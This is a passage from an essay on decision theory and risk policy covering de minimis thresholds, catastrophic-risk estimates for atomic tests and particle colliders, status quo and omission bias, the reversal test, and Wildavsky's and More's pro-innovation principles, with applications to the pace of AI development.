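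Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates of the chance of extinction. This works for measures with small downsides, such as requiring developers to report accidents, which are worthwhile whether the chance is 5% or 0.01%. It doesn't settle whether to halt AI development for decades. If a halt removed the whole risk, it would save 400 million lives on average at 5% but 800,000 at 0.01%, and the benefits it delayed could easily be worth more than 800,000 lives but less than 400 million.

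## Is any probability of global catastrophe small enough to accept?

The obvious way to avoid fanaticism is to set a de minimis threshold, a probability below which people may ignore or accept a risk. If the threshold is one in a million, the regulator can approve the vaccine with a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction, and Pascal can refuse to give the mugger his wallet. Boyer-Kassem notes that regulatory agencies use such thresholds because otherwise precaution might apply to any far-fetched danger.

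Someone has to choose the threshold below which a risk can be ignored. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) discusses three proposals that Martin Peterson rejected in 2002. The first is to ignore any risk no greater than the natural risk of the same kind, but some natural risks, such as radon gas, are serious. The second is to ignore harm that nobody could later detect, but a substance that raises the chance of death from 10% to 10.5% kills as many people as one that raises it from almost nothing to 0.5%, even though only the latter leaves identifiable victims. The third is to ignore risks up to a fixed probability, but it seems arbitrary to ignore a risk of one in a million and not a slightly larger one.

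Peterson settled for a vague limit, with some risks, such as one in a trillion, clearly below it. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether a risk is small enough to accept depends on how many people face it. If the world had 10²⁰ people, a one-in-a-trillion risk to each of them would kill 100 million. Likewise, at today's population, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an average loss of 8,000 lives.

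### A thousand policies under the limit

Suppose a government approves any worthwhile policy whose chance of causing extinction is below one in a million. Over the years it approves 1,000 policies, each with a 9 in 10 million chance. The chance that at least one of them causes extinction is about 0.09%, which is 900 times the limit. The government would have rejected the 1,000 policies if it had assessed them as a single programme. An inventor could also get a dangerous project approved by splitting it into parts.

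Lowering the threshold doesn't remove the problem, because enough policies would still add up to the same total risk. The government could instead limit the total risk to one in a million. The first policy would then use up nine tenths of that limit, and the government would have to refuse an identical second one.

### Why small differences and thresholds cause trouble

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that this kind of trouble is unavoidable. He started from a weak rule that he thought every defender of precaution should accept. If two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, people should choose the other, unless the chances are negligible. He proved that this rule conflicts with three conditions taken together:

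- preferences put all the options in a consistent order, which includes transitivity;
- an option that turns out at least as well as another whatever happens is not the worse choice;
- a change in the chance of ordinary benefits can exactly make up for some change in the chance of catastrophe.

Steel objected to the last condition because people who can only rank evidence as "strong", "some" or "minimal" cannot say which benefit exactly offsets which risk. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* answers him with a stronger theorem, which drops the second condition and assumes only that some benefit can at least make up for some added risk. The theorem also doesn't need numerical probabilities, only judgments that one outcome is likelier than another.

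The proof generalizes the cycle among the three pesticides. Each step adds too little risk to matter and enough food to make up for that risk, so by transitivity the last pesticide is at least as good as the first. But the steps together add enough risk for the precautionary rule to apply, so the first is better than the last.

A fixed threshold avoids the cycle, because every option is either above the limit or not. But it breaks a different condition, which Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance. The condition implies, for example, that someone who prefers living in Boston to Miami in every season should prefer living in Boston all year. It applies only when the parts don't affect one another. Someone could reasonably enjoy a few drinks on any given evening but prefer never drinking to drinking every evening, because the effects build up.

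Suppose the limit is one in a million and two chemicals each carry a 0.6-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. They don't interact, and the extra food from each makes up for its risk. The rule approves each chemical but rejects the pair, because together they carry 1.2 in a million. Stefánsson accepts that this may not be an inconsistency in the usual sense, but it makes the rule hard to apply. A regulator has to consider together every chemical that anyone will ever propose, instead of judging each one when a farmer applies to use it.

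Both theorems assume that some increase in the chance of catastrophe is worth accepting for a large enough ordinary benefit, though the threshold theorem doesn't require this for a risk exactly at the limit. Stefánsson's example is AI research, which most people support for benefits such as fewer traffic deaths, even when they know that scholars have warned of catastrophe. Neither theorem applies to people who reject all such trade-offs, as Boyer-Kassem thinks defenders of precaution should. But rejecting them all leads to fanaticism, which the threshold was meant to avoid.

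Weighing expected losses avoids both problems. If the regulator counts extinction as the loss of eight billion lives, each policy on the government's list carries an expected loss of 7,200 lives. She approves a policy if it saves more lives than that, and policies that are worth having separately are then worth having together. Someone who thinks ruin is infinitely bad can't use this method, because it requires a finite value for extinction.

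### Is a threshold still useful in practice?

Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that a threshold isn't reliable even as a shortcut that only has to give the right answer most of the time. If a contaminant gives each person in a town of 1,000 a one-in-a-million chance of dying, the chance that anyone there dies is about one in 1,000, so the town council might ignore it. But if 5,000 such towns have the contaminant, five people will die on average, and the chance that nobody dies is less than 1%.

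If officials apply the rule town by town, they ignore deaths that are almost certain. Applying it to everyone requires them to predict a chemical's effects on future people and which other chemicals governments will approve. Nobody can do that, so the rule no longer saves them any work.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to ignoring small risks completely. Suppose a town is choosing between two playground paints that are the same except that one contains a chemical that could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. The town should obviously choose the other paint, but a rule that ignores the risk treats the two as equally good. Officials can easily meet this objection by considering small risks when nothing else separates the options, but the problem of the towns remains.

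*On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle* (Aven and Seif, 2022) defends the threshold as useful for handling risk in practice. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) is a reply to that paper. The two sides partly answer different questions. An agency with a small staff has to leave some risks unexamined, and it can reasonably skip the smallest ones first. That justifies a rule about which risks to study first, which is weaker than a rule about which risks are safe.

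In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, the philosopher Martin Smith proposes ignoring only risks that are sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable. Winning a lottery is improbable but not abnormal, because some ticket has to win. The proposal helps with the thousand policies, because a thousand abnormal accidents don't add up to a normal one in the way that small probabilities add up to a large one. But for ruin this is a weakness, because the chance that at least one of the accidents happens still rises with their number. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raised three objections in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory*, and Smith replied to them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

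### Igniting the atmosphere

Scientists have twice had to consider whether an experiment might end the world. The first time was at Los Alamos in the 1940s, before the first atomic bomb test, when physicists asked whether the explosion might start a fusion chain reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere.

Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and a colleague gave strong physical reasons why the reaction would not spread. They also mentioned a "distant probability" that it might spread in a more complicated way than they had analysed, and recommended more work. They did not estimate the chance of disaster.

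In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. She reported that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent couldn't find any calculation that would produce this figure. He asked Hans Bethe, a key figure at Los Alamos, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was much too large.

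The figure is therefore no evidence of how dangerous the test was. It does suggest what risk Compton thought was acceptable, since he apparently never corrected the interview. With eight billion people alive today, a three-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean 24,000 deaths on average. Compton was comparing that risk with the benefit of having the bomb in a world war, so a peacetime experiment would need a different justification.

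### The colliders at Brookhaven and CERN

The second case concerned particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in New York in 2000, some people worried that it might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert atomic nuclei into more of itself. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it might consume the Earth.

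Brookhaven's panel of physicists concluded that theory "firmly excluded" such a catastrophe, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). The panel also pointed out that the Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of bombardment by cosmic rays. The panel and a group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, used evidence of this kind to calculate upper limits on the risk.

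Kent criticizes the CERN group for calling its main limit, two chances in 100 million of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life, a safe and stringent bound. With six billion people alive, that limit allows up to 120 deaths on average. Kent argues that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad.

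The group also claimed that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as the upper limit they had calculated, the chance of destroying the Earth over that period would be about 63%. In the first version of their report, the Brookhaven panel said that a limit of about one in 10,000 left a "comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them, and they declined to say what limit would be acceptable.

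Kent derived his own limit from British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. If a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing about five people is the highest acceptable risk, the equivalent limit for killing six billion is about one in 10¹⁵ a year. If future generations count too, and humanity could last another billion years, the limit becomes one in 10²².

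Some physicists and officials preferred an "asteroid test", which allows an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. Kent answers that one danger doesn't justify adding another. Everyone alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, but that wouldn't excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year. He is right about avoidable risks that bring little benefit. But he admits that his own limit doesn't account for an experiment's benefits, which might include a discovery that saves many lives.

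His figures are also upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. If the theory is correct, the chance of a strangelet disaster is zero, but it is hard to know how much to trust the theory.

### When the calculation may be wrong

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised similar fears, mainly about black holes. Physicists published no odds of a disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. That is far below any threshold discussed here, even Kent's strictest. But physicists can hardly be that sure that they haven't made a mistake.

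Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this matters. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its argument is sound. The probability that people need also includes the cases in which the argument is unsound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

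Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument contains a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw adds about one in a million to the risk. The total is about 1,000 times the report's figure, which puts it just above a one-in-a-million threshold instead of far below it.

A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. One study estimated that if all biomedical journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, they would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of their papers. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. For example, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model.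 They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15.

The collider reports had flaws too. The CERN group's strangelet argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that the argument fails. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the safety case had overlooked survivorship bias in the Earth's record. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

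Extra uncertainty could raise an estimate of one in a billion far more than lower it, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. A 50% estimate could move as easily in either direction. Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and people should accept the report's figure, the weighted average of the two answers is about one in 10 million, still 100 times the report's figure.

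The weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. For the LHC to be acceptable, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be overconfident to assume it is that low without further argument.

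Their caution is reasonable, but a failed proof of safety isn't evidence of danger. A strangelet disaster requires several unsupported hypotheses to be true together. If a flaw in the theory left three of them with an independent 10% chance each, the chance of all three being true would be 0.1%, which is barely acceptable on these figures. At 20% each, it would be 0.8%, which is too high.

Independent arguments can lower the estimated risk. In their 2008 study of black holes at the LHC, Mangano and Steven Giddings argue that any black holes would quickly evaporate, that any that didn't would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that if they did lose it, such black holes would already have destroyed dense stars. If each argument independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The arguments share some physics, so the real chance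 is higher.

Ord and colleagues don't think their method forbids everything. Dropping a pencil might somehow end the world, but so might not dropping it, and with no mechanism for either, the two risks cancel out. This reply doesn't cover colliders, where somebody has described a mechanism. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* recommends appointing people to look for flaws in the safety case, because researchers normally dismiss ideas with a 1% chance of being right, which is dangerous when the mistake could end the world.

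### Official limits and AI

Regulators set numerical limits for many hazards, but almost always for accidents that society would survive. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its framework in 2001, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986. The table compares both with the limits for global catastrophe.

| Limit | Highest acceptable chance | Reason |
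|---|---|---|
| HSE, death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | Society's benefits can justify some risk to individuals, but no more than this |
| HSE, one accident killing 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year | Large accidents need a limit of their own |
| US goal, prompt death of someone living near a reactor | About 1 in 2 million a year | A reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk from other accidents |
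| Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million, for the bomb tests | The war |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion a year | Nature already imposes this risk |
| Kent | Well below 1 in 10¹⁵ a year | Consistency with British rules on nuclear waste |

A limit on each person's risk can't distinguish ruin from ordinary accidents. The same one-in-a-million annual risk to everyone alive could mean about 8,000 separate deaths every year or a one-in-a-million chance each year that everyone dies at once.

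The HSE's limit on large accidents takes account of the number of deaths. Scaled in proportion from 50 deaths to eight billion, it becomes about one in 800 billion a year. Kent's limit is more than 1,000 times stricter, although both come from British safety policy, so the answer depends heavily on which official limit is the starting point.

Estimates of the risk from AI are far above either figure. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 is about one in 20,000 a year, some 40 million times the scaled HSE limit. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues on similar grounds that the objection about tiny probabilities doesn't apply to AI. It compares the debate to the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, before which engineers warned against the launch without large statistical trials to support them. Regulators often have to rely on rough expert judgment, and they are also making a choice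 when they do nothing.

Proposals for AI have been cautious about using a probability as the rule. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use limits on risk to help set limits on what their systems can do, and base decisions mainly on the capability limits, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers estimate a "Compton constant", the chance that a race to build advanced AI ends with people losing control of it. Developers could compare that number with a limit, but someone would still have to choose the limit.

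A strict limit would also be hard to satisfy. Suppose a company had to show that the yearly chance of catastrophe was below one in 800 billion, and its safety argument had a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. Catastrophe would have to be less likely than one in 800 million even if the argument were flawed. No developer could show that for a system whose risk experts put at several percent, so the limit would in practice be a ban. With a limit of one in a million a year, the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument would have to be below one in 1,000, and whether a developer had met that would at least be debatable.

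## Is precaution a bias toward the status quo?

People who demand near-certain safety from a new technology seldom demand it of life without that technology. Two biases may partly explain this. Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for the way things are, and omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. If these biases make refusing a technology feel safe, some precautionary rules may appeal to people because of the biases and not because of evidence about risk.

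### Experiments on status quo bias

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser put hypothetical decisions to 486 students, most of them in business school. In one, the students had inherited money and chose among a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some read only that they had inherited a large sum. Others read that much of it was already in one of the four investments and that moving it would cost almost nothing.

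When the money was not yet invested, 32% chose municipal bonds. The share rose to 47% when the money was already in those bonds and fell to 21% when it was in something else. Responses followed this order in 46 of the 66 cases tested. On average, an option that a share *s* of people chose under the neutral wording attracted about 0.17 + 0.83*s* as the status quo and 0.83*s* as an alternative to it. Two equally popular options would therefore split about 59 to 41 if one of them were the status quo, and an option that only 10% would otherwise pick would attract about 25% if it were the status quo.

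No money was at stake in these experiments, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the same tendency in Harvard employees' actual choices of health plan. In *Revisiting the status quo bias* (2021), Xiao, Piara and colleagues repeated four of the original questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans each. They found the bias in decisions about a safety budget, investments and jobs, but little sign of it in the choice of a car's colour.

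They suggest that changing a colour costs nothing and has a known result, whereas someone who changes jobs can't be sure of liking the new one. If so, some of what looks like bias is a reasonable response to uncertainty, which is what defenders of precaution say they are responding to.

### Omission bias and the vaccine

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students to imagine a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents it completely, but its side effects kill some children. The students had to name the highest death rate from side effects that a government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Even with 9 deaths from side effects, the vaccine would save one child in every 10,000.

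Only 9% of the students accepted a rate of 9 or more, while 57% gave answers between 1 and 8, and 23% would tolerate no deaths. When the researchers added that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway, 47% accepted a rate of 9. The students evidently objected to causing the death of a child who would otherwise have lived. One participant in a pilot study wrote that he would feel more responsible if his child died from the vaccine than from the flu, and added "sounds strange, I know".

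Some philosophers would call this a moral principle, not a bias. Ritov and Baron answer that each child has a lower chance of dying with the vaccine, so each would want the adults to choose it. Dislike of compulsion doesn't explain the result either. In a second experiment, 28 students set an average limit of about 5.5 deaths when deciding for their own child and 5.8 when deciding on a law.

Students in the second experiment read that only 100 children in 10,000 were susceptible to the vaccine's side effects, and that no available test could identify them. This didn't change any child's overall risk, but it lowered the average limit from 5.5 to 4.4. When they read the same about susceptibility to the flu, the limit stayed at 5.5. Missing knowledge made students more reluctant to act when it concerned the effects of acting, but not when it concerned the effects of not acting. A regulator makes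 the same distinction by treating unknowns about a new crop as a reason to ban it but ignoring unknowns about future harvests without it.

The evidence for omission bias as a general tendency is fairly good but not uniform. FORRT's online replication record, in its entry *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, lists a successful 2020 replication, with 313 participants, of a related experiment on moral judgment. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combined 21 samples and found an average effect of a little under half a standard deviation. The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgments of blame, with some signs of publication bias. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute that the vaccination studies show such a bias at all.

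Omission bias would not always favour precaution, either. Ritov and Baron report that people in positions of responsibility sometimes lean towards acting. Regulators hold such positions, and for them acting may mean imposing a ban.

### Sunstein's explanation

Sunstein uses such findings to explain why the strong precautionary principle seems to guide people even though it forbids every option. He writes that the principle helps only if people "focus on a narrow subset of what is at stake". In his 2003 article he traced this narrow focus to several habits of mind, including loss aversion, attention to vivid dangers, and a belief that nature is benign.

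Loss aversion means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, recount an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Participants chose between a programme certain to save 200 of them and one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain programme was chosen by 72% of participants when it was described as saving 200 people, but by only 22% when it was described as letting 400 die. When people judge a new technology, they count its victims as losses and the people it would have saved only as missed gains.

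People think vivid dangers are more likely because they are easier to remember. Newspapers can print the name and photograph of a patient killed by a new drug, but nobody knows which patients would have lived if the drug had been released sooner.

People who believe that nature is benign will worry more about a synthetic chemical than about a more harmful natural one. Ritov and Baron noticed a similar pattern in public policy, where people seemed to put more effort into addressing the small, poorly known risks of genetic engineering than the large, well-known risk of radon, a naturally occurring gas. *Nudging Immunity* describes research in which a preference for natural things and omission bias each predicted whether adults got a flu vaccination, though it adds that these tendencies aren't necessarily irrational.

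Sunstein's account explains why people might believe the strong principle works, but a biased person can still be right about a particular danger. When only one option risks ruin, the bounded version of ruin-based precaution gives an answer even to someone who considers the risks of every option. The biases matter more when people decide which options carry that risk. A virus escaping from a laboratory is easy to picture, but it is much harder to blame a pandemic's spread on the closure of a laboratory that would have developed a vaccine.

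### The reversal test

Supporters of a technology may also be biased, in favour of novelty, so the two sides can't settle their dispute by accusing each other of bias. Bostrom and Ord therefore proposed a test for status quo bias. Their example is a safe and affordable genetic treatment that raises human intelligence. Critics had predicted that smarter people would be more easily bored, compete more fiercely or invent worse weapons, and concluded that the treatment would do more harm than good.

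Bostrom and Ord ask critics of safely raising intelligence whether it would be good to lower it instead, by an equally safe method. Nearly all of them would say no. They then have to believe that the present level is better than both a slightly higher one and a slightly lower one. Intelligence could take a wide range of levels, and very few of these can be better than the levels just above and below them. It would be a surprising coincidence if the actual level were one of those few, so unless the critics can explain why it is, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

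Some preferences for the present pass the test easily. Natural selection has probably kept the human heart close to the best size for the body, because people with badly proportioned hearts would have died younger. Making everyone four inches taller would require new clothes, vehicles and doorways for no obvious benefit. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, seems to think parents should have less control over their children's traits than they do now, so the test gives no reason to suspect him of status quo bias.

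Bostrom and Ord reject the arguments they consider for keeping human intelligence at its present level. Evolution doesn't show that this level is best, since scarce food and the width of the birth canal limited the size of our ancestors' brains, and modern farming and surgery have eased both limits. Schools would have to change their curricula only once, whereas the benefits would be permanent. Uncertainty alone is no objection, because the results might be better than expected as well as worse.

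### The double reversal test

Judgments about transition costs can themselves be biased, so Bostrom and Ord added a second test that doesn't require anyone to estimate those costs separately. It has the following steps:

1. A poison that nobody can remove enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. A gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Most people would use the therapy.
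2. Years later, the poison is about to disappear. The therapy still works, so everyone will become more intelligent than people were before the poisoning.
3. Someone proposes adding new poison to keep intelligence where it is. Almost everyone would find this absurd.

Bostrom and Ord imagine a poison in the water supply that damages people's brains, and a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Years later the poison is about to clear, which would leave people more intelligent than they originally were unless a new poison is added. Anyone who refuses to add it accepts that rise, even after considering the difficulty of adjusting, the risks and the doubts about creating different kinds of people. Bostrom and Ord conclude that it would have been good to use the therapy even if the water had always been clean.

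A critic can still object that people in the poisoning story have lived with the therapy for years and would have noticed a serious side effect, while people in the original case have no such experience. Bostrom and Ord avoid this objection by assuming that the treatment is medically safe. A defender of ruin-based precaution would reject that assumption for most new technologies, since their safety is the point in dispute.

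### Applying the tests to the speed of AI development

The reversal test applies to anything that varies by degree, including the pace of AI development. Suppose a minister opposes a law that would slow AI companies down, because it would delay new medicines, and opposes subsidies that would speed them up, because safety researchers would fall behind. She has to explain why the present pace is better than a slower or faster one. That pace depends on what investors spend, how many chips factories can make and what researchers happen to discover, and nobody chose it to balance medicines against safety. If it rises next year, she will have to say whether the new pace has become the best one.

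Campaigners who want slower progress and those who want faster progress both pass the test, because neither group defends the present pace. Passing the test doesn't show that either group is right.

The result also depends on which quantity people consider. Bostrom and Ord distinguish two meanings of "status quo", the present value of a quantity and whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. Someone who wants to halt AI at its present abilities preserves the first but proposes a drastic change of pace. A critic can ask her whether less capable AI would be better still and, if not, why today's abilities are the best. An opponent of all regulation preserves the second, leaving the pace to take its course while abilities change quickly.

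The double reversal test can also support either side. Suppose a chip shortage threatened to cut the pace by a third, and the minister subsidised factories to keep it up. When the shortage ended, the subsidy would push the pace above today's. If she would keep the subsidy then, she has a reason to introduce it now. Suppose instead that a discovery threatened to raise the pace by a third, and she imposed stricter safety checks to hold it down. When the effect of the discovery wore off, the checks would make progress slower than it is today. If she would keep them then, she has a reason to introduce them now. If she would keep the subsidy in the first case and the checks in the second, she thinks the present pace is worse than both a faster one and a slower one, which is the opposite of her original view.

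### Reasons to keep things as they are

The minister may have a good answer to the reversal test, which works best for small changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. A wide range of speeds is more likely to contain the best speed than a narrow one, so rejecting both a total halt and a doubling of speed is no sign of bias. Small changes may also not be worth making. Bostrom and Ord mention the metric system, which few people doubt is better than American units, though the cost of switching may be greater than the benefit.

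Irreversibility is a different kind of reason. It favours slowing AI development rather than keeping the present pace, unless the delay also does lasting harm. A government that has slowed development can usually speed it up again, but nobody can withdraw the method for building a system once it is public.

Existing things may also have value because they exist. In one experiment, researchers gave students either a mug or a bar of Swiss chocolate, and about 90% declined to swap it for the other. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have been attached to their gifts, which would not be a mistake. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. For example, a village might keep its old church even though an architect could build a finer one. In 2015 the philosopher Jacob Nebel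 argued that status quo bias can be rational if a view like this is correct. Xiao and colleagues include his work among the rational explanations of the preference for the status quo.

Cohen's view gives critics of enhancement a reason to reject changes in both directions, as the reversal test requires. It helps the minister less, because hardly anyone cherishes a rate of progress. A teacher who values present ways of teaching has a reason to resist AI that would replace them, but those ways will disappear at the present pace too, so her reason supports slowing down. Cohen's view also strengthens the case against ruin, since extinction would destroy nearly everything people value. But he didn't think existing value outweighs every improvement, so his view can't show that no benefit is worth any risk of ruin.

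Clarke (2016) argues that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord missed, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord claimed.

### Nature's long record

The earth's long survival is evidence for preferring what is old. Taleb and colleagues argue that natural changes usually begin locally, and that oceans, deserts and mountains stop most of them from spreading. Even forest fires, among the largest such events that people commonly see, affect only a small part of the planet. But Taleb and colleagues treat a new technology's own record of causing no harm as almost no evidence that it is safe.

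The length of the record can justify much of this apparent double standard. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. By the 3/*n* rule for *n* trials without a disaster, the yearly chance of natural extinction is probably below one in 100,000. For a technology used for 30 years without a disaster, the same rule allows a yearly chance of disaster of up to 10%. Experience alone therefore gives far more assurance about nature than about the technology. The short record doesn't show that the technology is dangerous, and engineers may have other grounds for thinking the chance is far smaller.

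The survival record has limits besides the fact that only survivors can look back on it. Bostrom and Ord say that an evolved trait is likely to be at its best level only if its role and trade-offs haven't changed and evolution had enough time to find that level. A survival record depends on conditions staying the same too, and most of this one comes from before industry. Bostrom and Ord also require that what helped people reproduce is what makes their lives go well, which is often false. Taleb and colleagues don't need this condition, because their argument is about survival rather than happiness.

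For AI, the record supports a world without advanced AI, or at most one with today's systems. It doesn't support the present pace, which brings systems that nobody has tried before. Someone who wants to halt AI can therefore argue that today's level is special because people have no experience beyond it. But people could have said the same about every earlier technology, so she also needs evidence that the next systems are dangerous.

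### When only one direction risks ruin

Suppose that faster progress raises the chance of ruin and slower progress lowers it without creating dangers of its own. The minister then has a good reason to reject a faster pace, but she still has to explain why she won't accept a slower one. The figures in the table are invented, and ruin counts as a loss of 10,000 units.

| Pace | Benefits | Chance of ruin | Expected value | If ruin is twice as likely | If ruin is a quarter as likely |
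|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present pace | 60 | 0.1% | 50 | 40 | 57.5 |
| Present pace | 100 | 0.4% | 60 | 20 | 90 |
| One and a half times the present pace | 130 | 1% | 30 | −70 | 105 |

The present pace is best only if the true chances of ruin are between half and about one and a third times the original estimates. Above that range the slower pace is best, and below it the faster pace is. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are nowhere near that precise, since the specialists' figure in the 2022 tournament was about eight times the superforecasters'. The minister might be right about the best pace, but she can't know it from such estimates.

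Someone who holds that no benefit can make up for a genuine chance of ruin has to reject all three paces, because each carries one. She would have to stop AI development, or change it until the chance was gone. Either would depart much further from present practice than a subsidy or a safety law, so status quo bias is a poor explanation of her view. The test can't show whether her estimate of the danger is sound, or whether stopping would also risk ruin.

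## What do the proactionary principle and permissionless innovation offer instead?

Under the reversal test, people who prefer the present have to give a reason. Some writers go further and argue that people should be free to try new things unless somebody shows good reason to stop them. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, the philosopher Max More and the policy analyst Adam Thierer each worked out a version of this view, and the physicist David Deutsch attacks precaution on related grounds. All four face the difficulty that people can learn only from mistakes they survive.

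### Wildavsky on trial and error

On 1 April 1979, four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky wrote to *American Scientist* to defend his earlier claim that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) argues that people can't do anything new if they must first know how it will turn out. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones become safer because engineers correct faults that appear only in use. Stopping development early therefore leaves a technology at its most dangerous stage.

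His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) turned this into a general theory. It contrasts anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the capacity to recover from harm. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, explains that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how probable it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires general resources such as wealth, knowledge and organization, which a society can use against dangers that nobody foresaw.

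According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky prefers anticipation only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Otherwise he relies mainly on resilience. He judges a trial by its net benefit and would not make innovators prove that no harm will occur. When harm occurs, he wants engineers to correct the design and courts to make those at fault pay.

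Wildavsky's main evidence is that rich, inventive societies have become safer. The yearly death rate in the United States fell from about 1,620 per 100,000 people in the early 1900s to 840 in 2003, while industry introduced thousands of new products. He concluded that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short argues that part of the gain came from public health monitoring, which governments might not have built if they had followed Wildavsky's advice. Martin Katzman's review of *Searching for Safety* notes that wealth explains less about longevity among places already rich, since people in Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada. A falling death rate also can't rule out future ruin, because it shows only that past errors were survivable.

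Wildavsky also proposed a "rule of sacrifice", by which a system stays safe because its parts take risks and some fail. He added that backups protect the system only if they fail independently of the parts they back up. Short calls this condition critical because closely connected systems often violate it. Taleb and colleagues distinguish local from systemic harm in almost the same way, arguing that people learn from local failures but not from global ones.

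Suppose engineers will make 50 errors while working the faults out of a technology. If each error has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being ruinous, the chance of ruin is about 4.9%. If each has a 1 in a million chance, it is about 0.005%. Trial and error is reckless in the first case and a good method in the second, but engineers who have survived 40 errors can't tell from that record which case they are in.

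Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In the 1979 letter, he proposed guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils and leaving the rest to resilience. He also said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry, because a country with varied energy sources can respond to surprises. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) described a society that believes the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. Such a society, they wrote, would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". This is very close to the idea of ruin in Taleb and colleagues' paper, published 36 years later.

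But he would not have accepted their infinite cost. The letter objects that counting future people as a constituency gives even one person's preference infinite value when extended forever, and so penalizes people alive now.

### The proactionary principle

More wrote the proactionary principle as a replacement for the precautionary principle, after a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, a group he chaired that promoted using technology to overcome human limits. More (2005), in *The Proactionary Principle*, a draft he circulated that November, gives ten rules:

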